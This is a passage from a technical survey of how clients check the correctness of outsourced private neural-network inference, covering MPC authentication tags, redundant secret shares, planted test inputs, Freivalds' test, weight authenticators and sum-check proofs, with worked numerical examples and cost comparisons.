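SPDZ offers only security with abort. Damgård and colleagues note that identifying the cheater is possible, but they did not know how to do it while keeping each server's workload low. In their version, the key becomes public in step 3, so the next computation needs a new one. Later versions compare the two sides using shares and keep the key secret.

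### Sacrificing one triple to test another

A triple can be wrong even if its tag is valid. If someone prepared c = 55 instead of 54, the servers would hold a valid tag of 55, and every product that used this triple would be off by one. This can happen in SPDZ because the servers make the triples with homomorphic encryption and decrypt the results jointly, and a malicious server can add an error of its choice during the decryption.

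The servers therefore use up a second triple to test the first. Suppose the second triple is f = 11, g = 8 and h = 88. After both triples are fixed, the servers open a random number t, say 5. They then open ρ = ta − f = 89 and σ = b − g = 25, and finally

$$t c - h - \sigma f - \rho g - \sigma \rho.$$

In this example, the expression equals 270 − 88 − 275 − 712 − 2225 = −3030, which is a multiple of 101 and so leaves remainder 0. If c were 55, the remainder would be 5. If c is too large by Δ and h by Δ′, the result is tΔ − Δ′. A cheating server that adds 1 to c and 5 to h passes the check only if t is 5, which again has probability 1/p. The servers then discard the second triple, because the opened numbers reveal how it relates to the first. They can test all their triples offline with the same t.

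Each multiplication thus uses at least two triples. On 2012 hardware with three servers, preparing one 64-bit multiplication took about 13 milliseconds and carrying it out took 0.05 milliseconds. At that rate, a million multiplications would need 3.6 hours of preparation and 50 seconds online. The encryption used for the triples has to support only one level of multiplication, so it needs no bootstrapping.

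### Tags modulo a power of two

Many inference systems calculate modulo 2^64, where SPDZ tags are almost useless. With a modulus of 256, for example, a server that adds 128 to a value has to add 128α to the tag, where α is the secret key. This is 0 modulo 256 if the key is even and 128 if it is odd, so the server only has to guess which, and it succeeds half the time. Adding 128 is also the most damaging change it could make, because it flips the top bit and therefore the sign. A prime modulus prevents this attack because different keys always require different shifts.

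*SPDZ2k* (Cramer, Damgård and colleagues, 2018) describes tags that work modulo 2^k and are about as efficient as the ones for primes. The servers calculate with s extra bits that are not part of the value, and choose an s-bit key. With eight data bits and eight extra bits, they work modulo 65,536. Anyone who adds 128 to the value must now shift the tag by an amount that is different for each of the 256 possible keys, so a guess has a 1 in 256 chance of succeeding. In general, the chance of forging a single value is 2^(−s). Forty extra bits would reduce it to about one in a trillion, but each 64-bit number would then take up 104 bits.

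### Handing the answer to the clinic

The clinic is not one of the servers, so it does not take part in the tag check. It must rely on at least one honest server, which withholds its share of the answer if the check fails. A cheating server can still send the clinic a false share after the check.

To prevent this, the servers generate a fresh random key β, which none of them knows, and multiply the answer y by it. They send the clinic their shares of y, β and βy. If y is 35 and β is 40, the clinic recovers 35, 40 and 87. It accepts the answer because 40 × 35 = 1400, which is 87 modulo 101. A server that adds 1 to the answer would have to add 40 to the product to pass the check, but it doesn't know β.

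This simple version still allows selective failure. A server that suspects the answer is 35 can add 1 to its share of β and 35 to its share of the product. The clinic then recovers 41 and 21, and accepts because 41 × 35 leaves a remainder of 21. If the answer is anything else, the clinic rejects it, so the server can learn from the clinic's reaction whether its guess was right. This matters a lot when the only possible answers are "bleed" and "no bleed". The remedy is to send a second random number v along with βv. Any change to β then spoils this second product too, whatever the answer is. The clinic does only two multiplications and a few additions for each number in the answer.

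These checks fail if both servers collude, because the servers can pool their shares of β and compute a valid product for any answer. They would fail even if the clinic chose the key and kept it to itself. The clinic would still have to send the servers shares of its input, 7, and of the tag, 17 × 7, which is 18 modulo 101. Servers that pooled these shares could divide 18 by 7 modulo 101 and recover the key, 17. If all the servers are corrupt, the clinic needs a proof that it can check without trusting any of them.

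### Spare shares under an honest majority

Shamir shares can expose errors without any key. To share 9 among four servers, the client might choose the line 9 + 4z modulo 101 and send them its values at z = 1 to 4, which are 13, 17, 21 and 25. Suppose server 3 later reports 50 instead of 21. Any two shares determine a line, so the client can compute the secret in six ways:

| Servers | Secret recovered |
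|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 9 |
| 1 and 4 | 9 |
| 2 and 4 | 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 45 |
| 2 and 3 | 52 |
| 3 and 4 | 24 |

The shares from servers 1, 2 and 4 lie on one line, and no other line passes through more than two of the points. If at most one share is false, the secret must be 9 and server 3 must have sent the false share. With shares from only servers 1 to 3, the three possible pairs would give 9, 45 and 52 as the secret. The client would know that something was wrong but not which value was correct.

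If up to t servers may pool their shares without learning anything, the polynomial has degree t. Two different polynomials of this degree agree in at most t places, so turning the shares of one secret into valid shares of another requires changing at least n − t of the n shares. The client can therefore detect up to n − t − 1 false shares and correct half as many, rounded down.

| Servers n | Threshold t | False shares detected | False shares corrected |
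|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If up to t servers might both collude and cheat, the client needs at least 2t + 1 servers (an honest majority) to detect false shares and at least 3t + 1 to correct them. A missing share takes half as much redundancy to correct as a false one, because the client knows which share is missing. Shamir shares form a Reed–Solomon code, like the data on a CD or in a QR code. With many servers, the client can use the Berlekamp–Welch algorithm, which finds the false shares by solving linear equations instead of trying every combination.

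Within these limits the soundness error is zero, but beyond them the check gives no protection. With three servers, servers 2 and 3 can work out the line together and report 18 and 23. Those values and server 1's correct value of 13 all lie on the line 8 + 5z, so the client accepts 8.

### The gap at multiplication

Products of Shamir shares have less redundancy, because they lie on a polynomial of degree 2t. In the earlier example, the three servers held the products 23, 24 and 38, which lie on a parabola. If server 3 reports 39 instead of 38, the three points still lie on a parabola, but the result is 36 rather than 35. Once the servers reshare this false product at the lower degree, its shares are all consistent, so comparing shares later will not reveal the error.

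SSNet has this problem unless extra servers take part. In the set-ups that Zhang and colleagues tested, recovering a product also requires every server's share, because packing several numbers into a polynomial raises its degree. Packing therefore leaves no spare shares for checking.

Replicated shares also let the client detect cheating, but with three servers it can't identify the cheater. If the client splits 9 into 40, 25 and 45, each piece is stored on two of the three servers, so the client receives every piece twice when the servers send back their shares. At most one server cheats, so two matching copies must be correct. If two copies differ, the client stops, but it can't tell which of the two servers sent the wrong value. With four servers, each piece can be stored on three of them, and the client can take a majority vote.

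Adding shared numbers or multiplying them by public numbers keeps the copies equal. But a product of two shared numbers includes terms like x₁y₂, which only server 1 can compute. If that server adds 1 to its result before passing it on, the servers end up with matching copies of a wrong product. Protocols for three servers therefore need a separate check on multiplication, such as an authentication tag or the sacrifice's test against a random triple.

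### What the checks add to the cost of inference

Only a few systems for language models include such checks. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) examined 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and found that most of the evidence comes from semi-honest two-party protocols on models the size of BERT. Only one pair of systems had directly comparable results. The most reliable way to measure the overhead of the checks is therefore to run the same system with and without them.

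Falcon (2020) and SWIFT (2021) ran image classifiers on three servers, one of which could be malicious. In 2023, Privformer extended Falcon's protocol to a small transformer. Cheng, Xia and colleagues report in *Mosformer* that Privformer was about five times slower than Ditto, a semi-honest system for three servers. Falcon's comparison step took half of Privformer's running time on a local network and more than 80% over longer distances.

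Mosformer, published in 2025, uses function secret sharing to make comparisons more efficient. Each server in turn prepares keys for the other two, which check that the keys are correctly formed. A key pair represents a shared list of numbers that should contain a single 1, at a secret position, and zeros elsewhere. The two servers add up the list and open the total, which must be 1. They also multiply each entry by its position, add up the results and check that the sum matches the secret position. A list with 1, −1 and 1 at positions 2, 3 and 4 would pass both tests as if it had a single 1 at position 3, so the keys come with a proof that at most one entry is nonzero. During the online phase, all three pairs of servers carry out the comparison, and the servers verify the combined result with a tag check.

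Cheng and colleagues also built a semi-honest version by removing the checks. These are their results on a local network, for 128 input tokens with BERT-base and 64 with GPT-2:

| Model | Servers | Online time (s) | Offline time (s) | Online traffic (GB) | Offline traffic (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | semi-honest | 20 | 323 | 1.15 | 40.4 |
| BERT-base | one malicious | 59 | 548 | 4.60 | 67.4 |
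| GPT-2 | semi-honest | 9.7 | 160 | 0.45 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2 | one malicious | 39 | 274 | 3.07 | 33.7 |

The checks made the online phase three to four times slower and multiplied its traffic by four to seven. They added less to the offline phase, so the total time rose by a factor of only about 1.8. That seems a modest slowdown for detecting a malicious server.

Mosformer compares less favourably with other systems than the paper suggests. Cheng and colleagues correctly write that it is as fast online as semi-honest systems or faster. For BERT-base, Mosformer took 59 seconds online, while BumbleBee, a semi-honest system for two parties, took 185. But BumbleBee has no offline phase, and Mosformer took 607 seconds with preparation included. The servers could prepare overnight, but each inference needs a fresh 67 GB of prepared material.

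The protocol as written also draws the tag key from the same range as the data, modulo a power of two. An implementation would need extra bits like those in SPDZ2k. Without them, a server could change the top bit of a checked value and escape detection half the time.

*SMASH*, presented at USENIX Security in August 2026, is for larger groups of servers. Its traffic for nonlinear functions grows linearly with the number of servers, regardless of the function's complexity, and the number of online rounds stays constant. It ran up to 18.9 times faster than existing frameworks such as MP-SPDZ, a widely used library of multi-server protocols, and in the best case cut traffic by a factor of more than 100. These frameworks also protect against malicious servers, so the figures do not measure the overhead of that protection compared with a semi-honest system.

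When the client takes part in the computation, designers can make the protocol much more efficient by assuming that only one side might cheat. In Conan, Chen and colleagues assume that only the service provider might, and they report resource use one to two orders of magnitude lower than with conventional protocols against malicious parties.

Other systems assume the opposite, a malicious client and a semi-honest server. MUSE, which extends Delphi, uses tags to stop the client from extracting the model's weights, with about 15 times Delphi's overhead. *CRISP*, by Fang, Zheng and Gu, reduces this kind of overhead by using the imaginary part of each CKKS slot, which most systems leave empty. It puts the value in the real part and the tag in the imaginary part, so one multiplication by a weight updates both. Because both systems assume a semi-honest server, their tags protect the company but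 don't check the answer the clinic receives.

### Getting an answer despite a cheating server

Mosformer stops when it detects cheating, whereas SWIFT always delivers the answer. When two of SWIFT's three servers contradict each other, one of them must be the cheater, so the third must be honest. The other two then send it their data, and it finishes the computation on unencrypted numbers. The clinic gets its diagnosis, but the third server now sees the scan. Assuming that only one server cheats doesn't rule out that an honest server is curious about the data.

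*TrustDDL* (Nikiel, Mirabi and Binnig, 2024) lets three servers continue without handing everything to one of them. The client splits each number into two shares three times, using different random numbers each time. It might split 9 into 4 + 5, 11 − 2 and −6 + 15. For each split, two servers receive the first share and the remaining server receives the second.

- Server 1 receives 4, 11 and 15.
- Server 2 receives 11, −6 and 5.
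- Server 3 receives −6, 4 and −2.

No server has both halves of a split. To open the number, the servers first exchange hashes of their shares and then the shares themselves, so no server can choose a false share after seeing the others. Because some shares exist twice, each server can reconstruct the number in six ways. Suppose server 2 sends 14, −1 and 7 instead of its real shares. Server 1 then gets 11 and 11 from the first split, 12 and 9 from the second, and 14 and 9 from the third. The two elevens agree only because they contain the same false share, so server 1 compares only results from different splits. The closest pair is then 9 and 9, so server 1 uses 9.

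One cheating server can spoil at most four of the six results, so the computation never has to stop. But every server must work with three shares per number and reconstruct each opened value six times.

TrustDDL's privacy is weaker than its robustness. Nikiel and colleagues define the shares as real numbers, which cannot be uniformly random, so a share may reveal something about the size of the secret. For comparisons, TrustDDL uses the same kind of random positive factor as SSNet, but all three servers see the product and learn the sign, while only one does in SSNet. TrustDDL also assumes that a single trusted party owns both the data and the model and prepares the triples. This would suit a clinic that has trained its own network but can't run it.

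### Proving to outsiders who cheated

Publicly verifiable covert security gives honest parties a reasonable chance of catching a cheater, and if they catch one, they get evidence that convinces outsiders. A cheater may sometimes escape, but the risk of exposure may still deter a company that fears a public scandal more than a failed run. Covert security requires less work than full protection against malicious servers.

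*PFDLIS* (2019) applies the idea to neural networks with three servers and replicated shares. The client hides some inputs with known labels among its real ones. Each server signs a hash of its input shares, of every intermediate result it sends and of its final result. If the network does badly on the known inputs, the client concludes that one of the servers cheated. The model owner then takes the place of one server, receives the same shares, repeats that server's part of the computation and signs its own hashes. If the two sets of hashes differ, the server has cheated; otherwise the model owner checks the next server.

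The signatures prevent a server from denying what it sent. In a test on handwritten digits, with all parties on one computer, processing 100 images took 2.85 seconds, about 50% longer than without the signatures and hashes.

However, two signed hashes that differ prove only that two parties got different results. To know which result is correct, an outsider still has to trust the model owner or recompute the step. The model owner must also repeat the computation with the same random masks as the original run, or even an honest server's hashes won't match. The worst problem for the clinic is privacy. Each server has two of the three pieces of the input, so a model owner that checks two servers receives all three pieces and can read the scan.

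## Checks the client runs itself: planted inputs and random tests

In PFDLIS, the client detects a bad server by hiding images with known labels among its real ones. The servers don't have to do anything extra, so the clinic could do the same with protocols that have no tags or spare shares. The method works only if the servers can't tell which images are tests, and the secret sharing or encryption that keeps the scans private also hides the tests.

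### Planted inputs

*Privacy-preserving and verifiable deep learning inference based on secret sharing* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) presents PVDLI, a system that combines secret-shared inference with a check by the client. According to *Privacy-preserving and verifiable convolution neural network inference and training in cloud computing* (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2025), PVDLI injects data into the input that lets the client verify the result.

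In the simplest version, the clinic mixes its scan with T test scans whose diagnoses it knows and secret-shares each scan using fresh random numbers, so a cheating server can only guess which one is real. If the server falsifies one answer at random, the clinic detects it with probability T/(T + 1), the chance that the answer belongs to a test scan. With 99 tests, the server goes undetected once in a hundred attempts. Reducing this to one in a trillion would take about a trillion tests.

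Cao and colleagues tested PVDLI with a three-layer network on five handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection. It took 2.2 seconds and 12 MB of traffic, slightly less than Chameleon, which has no such check. They put its probability of detecting damaged weights at 80% but don't explain how they got this figure. If the damage is permanent, the client can repeat the test, and five independent tests would all miss it only 0.03% of the time. If the server falsifies only a single answer, the clinic can't catch it by repeating the test later.

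### Hiding copies of the real scan

Fusion makes the server's guess much harder. Dong and colleagues have the client submit the same scan several times, a method they call mix-and-check:

1. The client makes B copies of its scan and adds T test samples with known labels from a public collection.
2. It shuffles the B + T inputs at random.
3. The client and the server run the network on every input with an ordinary semi-honest protocol. Only the client learns the answers.
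4. The client accepts if enough of the tests have the right answer and all copies of the scan have the same answer.

To get a false diagnosis accepted, the server has to falsify all the copies in the same way and leave the tests alone. If it misses a copy, the answers disagree, and if it falsifies everything, the tests come out wrong. With two copies and two tests, for example, the copies can be in six different pairs of positions. The shuffle makes all six equally likely, so the server picks the right pair with a probability of 1/6. In general, its chance of falsifying exactly the B copies and none of the T tests is

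$$\frac{1}{\binom{B+T}{B}} = \frac{B!\,T!}{(B+T)!}.$$

Five copies and five tests reduce the server's chance of success to 1/252. With 22 copies and 22 tests, the chance is about one in 2.1 trillion, which is below 2^(−40), but the network runs 44 times instead of once. If the client used the same 44 runs for one copy and 43 tests, the server's chance would be 1/44.

A client with many scans needs fewer copies of each, because the copies of one scan are also hidden among the other scans. For R different scans, Dong and colleagues prove that the server succeeds with a probability of at most

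$$\frac{R}{\binom{RB+T}{B}},$$

as long as there are at least as many tests as copies. For a single scan, this is the same as the formula above. With 512 scans, five copies of each and 100 tests, it is about one in 2.2 trillion.

The table shows what this requires per scan for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, if the client always uses 100 tests and keeps the bound below 2^(−40). The last column is for a connection with a delay of 40 milliseconds.

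| Scans in the batch | Copies of each | Runs per scan | Traffic (GiB) | Time on a local network (min) | Time over a distance (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 20.5 | 39.9 | 20.4 | 34.2 |
| 32 | 7 | 10.1 | 19.7 | 10.1 | 16.9 |
| 128 | 6 | 6.8 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 11.3 |
| 512 | 5 | 5.2 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 8.7 |

Dong and colleagues point out that Fusion's results in the last row beat those of CrypTFlow2, a semi-honest protocol that takes 26.7 GiB and 10.2 minutes over a wide-area network. On a local network, however, CrypTFlow2 takes only 4.0 minutes and Fusion takes 1.3 times as long, although Dong and colleagues write in their introduction that Fusion is 1.3 times faster. The comparison also doesn't measure the overhead of the check, because Fusion runs on Cheetah, which is much faster than CrypTFlow2. Fusion takes 5.2 times as long as Cheetah alone in the last row and 20.5 times as long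 in the first.

Fusion is much faster than LevioSA, a protocol that uses cryptography to protect against malicious parties. Classifying 1,845 speech samples with a small network took Fusion 43 seconds and LevioSA 35 minutes, even though Fusion ran the network 9,325 times.

Dividing the ResNet-50 figures by the number of runs gives about 1.95 GiB and 1.7 minutes per long-distance run. A clinic with one urgent scan would have to run 22 copies of it and 22 tests, which would take about 86 GiB and more than an hour. Mix-and-check suits a clinic that can collect scans during the day and process them together overnight.

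The method also works under FHE, because two encryptions of the same scan look unrelated and a single server can't find the copies. For small networks, the check could add almost no computation, since a system like CryptoNets processes thousands of images at once and a clinic would rarely fill all the slots, leaving room for the copies. With secret sharing among several servers, the check fails if the servers collude, because they can reconstruct the inputs and see which are identical.

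### Where the odds are worse than one in a trillion

The bound assumes that the server has to answer every test correctly, but in Fusion the client tolerates some wrong answers, because even a good network misclassifies some images. Dong and colleagues suggest a threshold such as 95% accuracy on the tests, which allows one error in 22. The server can then falsify 23 answers instead of 22, and it succeeds if they include all 22 copies. This makes it 23 times as likely to succeed, with a chance of about one in 91 billion. In large batches the extra error hardly helps, because an additional false answer will probably fall on a copy of some other scan.

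A test can expose a false answer only if the correct answer to that test is different. If all the tests showed healthy heads, the server could return "no bleed" for everything and always pass. If half of the 22 tests show bleeds, only those 11 can expose a server that hides bleeds, and its chance of passing rises to one in 194 million. The clinic therefore needs 22 such tests for each kind of false answer it wants to detect.

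The threshold also measures the network's quality only roughly. With 100 tests and a threshold of 95%, a network whose true accuracy is 93% would pass 29% of the time, and an honest server running a network with exactly 95% accuracy would fail 38% of the time. A provider would have to promise less accuracy than it delivers to keep clients from repeatedly rejecting good answers.

A server that cheats only on rare inputs is a more serious problem. Fusion does not tie the server to particular weights, so the server can supply a network that is wrong on one scan in 10,000 and will probably pass all 100 tests. If the clinic's scan is one of the exceptions, all its copies get the same false answer, so extra copies don't help. The trillion-to-one odds apply only to a server that chooses which positions in the batch to falsify without knowing what they contain.

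A malicious server might also find out what the planted inputs contain. Chen and colleagues describe an attack on garbled circuits that no test of the answer can detect. They also describe one on oblivious transfer, which Cheetah uses. In a common version of oblivious transfer, the receiver sends two public keys but should know the secret key for only one, so it can open only one of the sender's two messages. A dishonest receiver generates both public keys with their secret keys and opens both messages.

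This undermines the correctness check as well. Mix-and-check relies on the server being unable to tell tests from real inputs, but the tests come from public collections that the server can download. A server that can see the inputs could answer correctly whenever it recognises a test and falsify the rest. Dong and colleagues' proof does not rule this out, because they assume that the semi-honest protocol keeps its secrets even when the server is malicious.

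Conan avoids the problem by tying the server to committed weights and protecting the computation with authentication codes. For a seven-layer network that classifies small colour images, each inference takes 76 seconds and 1.5 GB over a long-distance network. The server provides the commitment and the proof of accuracy only once, which adds 74 seconds when the accuracy test consists of a single image. Conan is slower than a single run of a semi-honest protocol, but the clinic needs no copies.

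### Freivalds' test for matrix products

A client that knows the weights can check a linear layer directly. It could repeat the matrix product, but Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster test in 1977. Suppose the server has to multiply

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad X = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

and returns

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

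The client draws a random row vector, say r = (1, 3), and computes two things:

- From the original matrices, it gets rW = (10, 14), and multiplying this by X gives (148, 172).
- From the server's answer, it gets rC = (19 + 3 × 43, 22 + 3 × 50), which is also (148, 172).

If the server had returned 51 instead of 50, the second result would be (148, 175), and the client would reject the answer. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while the test takes three million.

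Suppose the client calculates modulo a prime p, and one entry of the server's answer is wrong. The test misses this only if the errors in that column, each multiplied by the matching entry of r, add up to zero. Whatever the other entries of r are, only one of the p possible values for the entry that multiplies this error makes the sum zero. The soundness error is therefore at most 1/p, or less than one in two quintillion for the prime 2^61 − 1. Modulo 2^64, the test is as weak as SPDZ's original tags.

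The server must not know r before it answers. If it knew that r was (1, 3), it could add 3 to the 22 and subtract 1 from the 50. The second column would then be 25 and 49, and 25 + 3 × 49 is still 172.

Since the weights stay the same, the client can compute rW once and keep it, together with r, as a secret key. For each new input x with answer y, it then compares (rW)·x with r·y. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this check takes about 8,000 multiplications, while the layer itself takes 17 million. Reusing r is safe for a long time, because the server learns from each rejected answer only that r is not one of the few vectors that would have hidden that error.

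Freivalds' test suits secret sharing well when the model is public. Each server multiplies the weights by its share of the input and returns the result. The client knows which share it sent to each server, so it can check each result separately and learn which server cheated. Unlike tags on the shares, the test works even if all the servers collude. They can then read the scan, but they still don't know r, so they can't falsify the product undetected.

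### Who computes the nonlinear layers

ReLU is not a matrix product, so Freivalds' test doesn't apply to it. Either someone the client trusts has to compute the nonlinear layers, or the client needs another way to check them.

Slalom, which Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh presented in 2019, runs the checks in a sealed area of the server's processor. The sealed area is trustworthy but slow, so it sends every linear layer to an ordinary graphics processor next to it, checks the result with Freivalds' test, and computes ReLU and pooling itself. For several image classifiers, Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second as running the whole network in the sealed area. When it also hid the data from the graphics processor, it processed 4 to 11 times as many.

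Slalom hides a layer's input x much as Delphi does, with a random mask m and a value prepared in advance. For example, with the matrix W from above, x = (5, 7), m = (40, 90) and arithmetic modulo 101, the graphics processor receives x + m = (45, 97) and returns W(x + m) = (37, 18). The sealed processor subtracts Wm = (18, 76), which it prepared in advance, and gets (19, −58). Modulo 101, this is (19, 43), the first column of the product above.

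Preparing Wm takes as much work as computing the layer itself, and every input needs a new mask. Masking therefore helps a client that has idle time beforehand but later needs a quick answer. *VeriSplit* (2024) uses masks prepared in advance for small connected devices that outsource computations to untrusted workers. The workers commit to their results, and the device may check only some of them or wait until later. Late checking would suit a device that can undo a bad decision, but a clinic would want to check the result before treating a patient.

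With two servers that do not collude, the client doesn't have to prepare anything. It sends x + m to one server, which computes W(x + m), and m to the other, which computes Wm. The client subtracts Wm from W(x + m) to get Wx, computes ReLU on the unmasked result, and splits the output again for the next layer. This is additive secret sharing, except that the client subtracts the shares instead of adding them.

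The client then has to take part in every layer, as it does in Maverick, and receive all the intermediate results. In a standard ResNet, the first convolution turns one 512 × 512 slice of a CT scan into 64 maps of 256 × 256 numbers. With 64-bit numbers, the two servers would send the clinic 67 MB for this layer alone, which takes more than five seconds at 100 megabits per second. Dozens of smaller layers follow. The arrangement also only works if the clinic may see the intermediate results, which would reveal a lot about proprietary weights. Freivalds' test in this form requires the client to know the weights anyway.

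If the servers compute ReLU on shares instead, the clinic can disconnect, but it no longer sees the inputs and outputs of each layer. A server could then falsify a ReLU and still do all the matrix products correctly. *Range-Arithmetic* requires the server to supply proofs for the ReLU layers, while the client tests the matrix products separately. For a network with four layers and about 10,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits, the server needed 230 milliseconds and the client 154. An ordinary computer could run this network in well under a millisecond, so checking the answer took the client far longer than computing it would have. The method could save the client time only on much larger networks.

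### Sensitive samples

Planted inputs are not very good at detecting damage to a few weights, because the damage barely changes the output for most inputs. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) with weights 1 and −2 outputs 0 for the input (1, 1), because the sum is −1. If a fault changes the first weight from 1 to 1.5, the sum becomes −0.5 and the output is still 0. For the input (3, 1), the same fault changes the output from 1 to 2.5.

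In *Secure and verifiable inference in deep neural networks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) search for inputs like the second one, which they call sensitive samples. Their system, SecureDL, hides the inputs with levelled homomorphic encryption, which has no bootstrapping, and replaces the activation functions with low-degree polynomials. The client encrypts a sensitive sample, sends it like any other input and compares the answer with the original network's. Xu and colleagues report that even small changes to the weights are detectable in the output.

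A sensitive sample can expose a manipulated network that an ordinary test would miss, such as one with a few altered weights that cause errors only on rare scans. If the encryption scheme is approximate, like CKKS, the client has to tolerate small differences, so very small changes to the weights may go undetected.

Encryption hides a test sample's content from the server, but not its timing. If the clinic sends its tests every Monday morning, or only when it opens an account, the server can run the right network then and one that needs less computation the rest of the time. The clinic therefore has to send its tests at random among the real requests. Even then, if the server uses the wrong weights for only one request in a hundred, the clinic would need 299 tests for a 95% chance of hitting at least one bad run, no matter how sensitive the samples are to wrong weights.

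### Authenticators for the stored weights

Cao and colleagues check the stored weights without running the network. In their system, the model owner splits the weights among three servers using replicated shares and computes an authenticator for each row of every weight matrix. If we leave out the shares and the hashing of the weights, the authenticator for row i is

$$\sigma_i = \left(h_i \cdot u_1^{w_{i1}} \cdot u_2^{w_{i2}} \cdots u_s^{w_{is}}\right)^{k},$$

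where k is the owner's secret key, the u's are public, and h_i is a public value derived from the row number and the model's version. The calculation takes place in a group in which nobody can feasibly recover an exponent.

The weights are in the authenticators' exponents, so multiplying authenticators adds the corresponding rows. To check rows 3, 5 and 6, a client sends the servers the row numbers and a random multiplier for each. Each server multiplies its three rows by these multipliers, adds them, and returns the sum with the matching product of authenticators. The client uses the owner's public key to check whether the sum and product match. The servers mask the sums, so the client can check the weights without learning them.

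A challenge covers only some of the rows. If t of the N stored row shares are damaged and the client checks m rows on each of the three servers, it detects the damage with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{t}{N}\right)^{3m}.$$

The network that Cao and colleagues tested has 635 rows and therefore 1,905 row shares. With 32 of the shares damaged, checking 60 rows detects the damage 95% of the time, and checking 90 rows detects it 99% of the time. But if only one share is damaged, checking 90 rows detects it 14% of the time. To be sure of detecting it, the client would have to check all 635 rows.

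Cao and colleagues report detection rates of 99.9% for their own system, 97.7% for SecureDL and 80% for PVDLI when 2% of the rows are damaged and the client checks 30% of all rows. Their system took 0.1 seconds and used 6.8 MB to process the five handwritten digits, while SecureDL took 319 seconds and used 331 MB. Most of this difference comes from using secret shares instead of homomorphic encryption.

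The detection rates are not directly comparable because the methods check different things. PVDLI and SecureDL check the network's answers, so they can catch a server that stores the right weights but runs the wrong ones. The authenticators only show that the right weights are on the disk. A dishonest server could keep an intact copy to answer challenges and use a network that needs less computation for the scans, and no number of challenges would reveal this. Cao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the servers never alter the model on purpose, so their check is for disk failures and similar accidents.

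Honest servers can detect accidental changes much more simply, by each computing an ordinary hash of its file and comparing it with the hash the owner published. This detects even a single changed bit and takes a fraction of a second for a network of this size. By contrast, generating the authenticators took 90 seconds for about 44,000 weights. At that rate, a model with eight billion weights would take the same computer more than six months.

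The authenticators could even miss an accident that a hash would catch. The value h_i depends on the row number and version but not on the layer, so if a server mixed up two layers of the same size, along with their authenticators, every check would still succeed.

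## Proofs that accompany the answer

Freivalds' test requires the client to have the inputs and outputs of every matrix product. Alternatively, the server can send its answer with a proof that lets the client check the whole network, including the nonlinear layers, without seeing the intermediate values. Many of these proofs use the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992.

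### Sum-check on two short vectors

Suppose the client wants the inner product of (2, 5) and (3, 4), which is 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26. The protocol replaces each vector by the straight line that passes through its entries at X = 0 and X = 1. The two lines are 2 + 3X and 3 + X, and their product is

$$g(X) = (2 + 3X)(3 + X) = 6 + 11X + 3X^2.$$

1. The server claims that the answer is 26 and sends the polynomial 6 + 11X + 3X².
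2. The client checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26.
3. The client picks a random number, say 4, and computes g(4) = 6 + 44 + 48 = 98.
4. The client evaluates the two lines at 4, which gives 14 and 7, and checks that 14 × 7 = 98.

A server that claims 27 has to send a polynomial that passes step 2, such as 7 + 11X + 2X². At X = 4 this gives 83 instead of 98, so the client detects the false claim in step 4. The false polynomial differs from the true one by 1 − X², which is zero only at 1 and −1. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points. If the client picks its number at random from all the remainders modulo a prime p, the false claim therefore goes undetected with probability at most 2/p.

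For vectors this short, the protocol takes more work than the multiplication. Vectors with a million entries take 20 rounds. In each round, the server sends one such polynomial, and the client replies with a random number used to merge the entries in pairs, which halves the length of both vectors. The soundness error is at most 40/p, or less than one in 50 quadrillion for the prime 2^61 − 1.

Step 4 can also link layers. Suppose that 2 and 5 are weights, and 3 and 4 are the outputs of the previous layer. The client knows the weights and can compute the 14, but it has not seen the 3 or the 4. It lets the server supply the 7, checks that 14 × 7 = 98, and then must verify the 7. The 7 is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, −3 × 3 + 4 × 4, and the client knows the multipliers −3 and 4, so another sum-check can reduce the claim about the 7 to a claim about that layer's inputs. This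 continues back to the first layer, where the claim is about the client's own data and the client can check it directly. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum worked out this backward procedure in 2008 for any computation made of additions and multiplications.

### SafetyNets

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) applied the procedure to neural networks whose weights the client knows. Like CryptoNets, its networks use squares instead of ReLU. They also sum the values in each pooling window instead of taking the largest, and work with integers modulo a prime. The client computes the final softmax itself. Repeated squaring produces very large numbers, so two of the three tasks needed the prime 2^127 − 1. The restrictions did little harm on such small networks, one of which recognised handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy.

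Ghodsi and colleagues timed a speech recognition network with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons. Producing the proof added 5% to the server's running time. For a batch of 2,048 inputs, the proof required less than 8 KB of messages. The client's check was 8 to 82 times faster than running the network, depending on batch size. The soundness error was below one in a billion.

Much of this is due to batching. Multiplying a 2,000 × 2,000 weight matrix by 2,048 inputs takes about 8 billion multiplications, while the client's work is roughly proportional to the 4 million weights. For a single input, the layer takes only 4 million multiplications, so a clinic with one urgent scan would save little or nothing. One false answer also makes the client reject the entire batch.

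SafetyNets offers no privacy, because the server reads every input. Ghodsi and colleagues roughly compared it with CryptoNets on 4,096 handwritten digits. The client needed less than 10 seconds with SafetyNets and about 600 seconds with CryptoNets, mostly for encryption. They concluded that integrity seemed easier to achieve in practice than privacy.

### Hiding the weights but not the scan

If the weights are secret, the client can't compute the 14 in step 4. The server can instead commit to the weights beforehand and prove that the 14 agrees with the commitment. But every such number reveals something about the weights. If the client learns from another proof that the same line has the value 8 at X = 2, it can work out that the line is 2 + 3X and so learn both weights.

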